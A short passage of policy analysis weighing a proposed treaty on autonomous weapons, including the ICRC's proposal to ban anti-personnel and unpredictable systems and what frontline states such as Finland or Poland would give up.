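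A treaty of this kind would probably slow the spread of autonomous weapons more than it would slow the race between the leading armies. It would also be ready for governments to join if a disaster or a change of leader made them more willing, although the treaty on nuclear weapons shows that they may still not join.

What the treaty forbids will affect which countries can safely join. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. An army could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, and under some conditions against tanks. Finland or Poland would therefore give up less than under a complete ban. But Russia now attacks in Ukraine mostly with small groups of soldiers, so the drones that a threatened country most wants may be the ones that the ICRC would prohibit.
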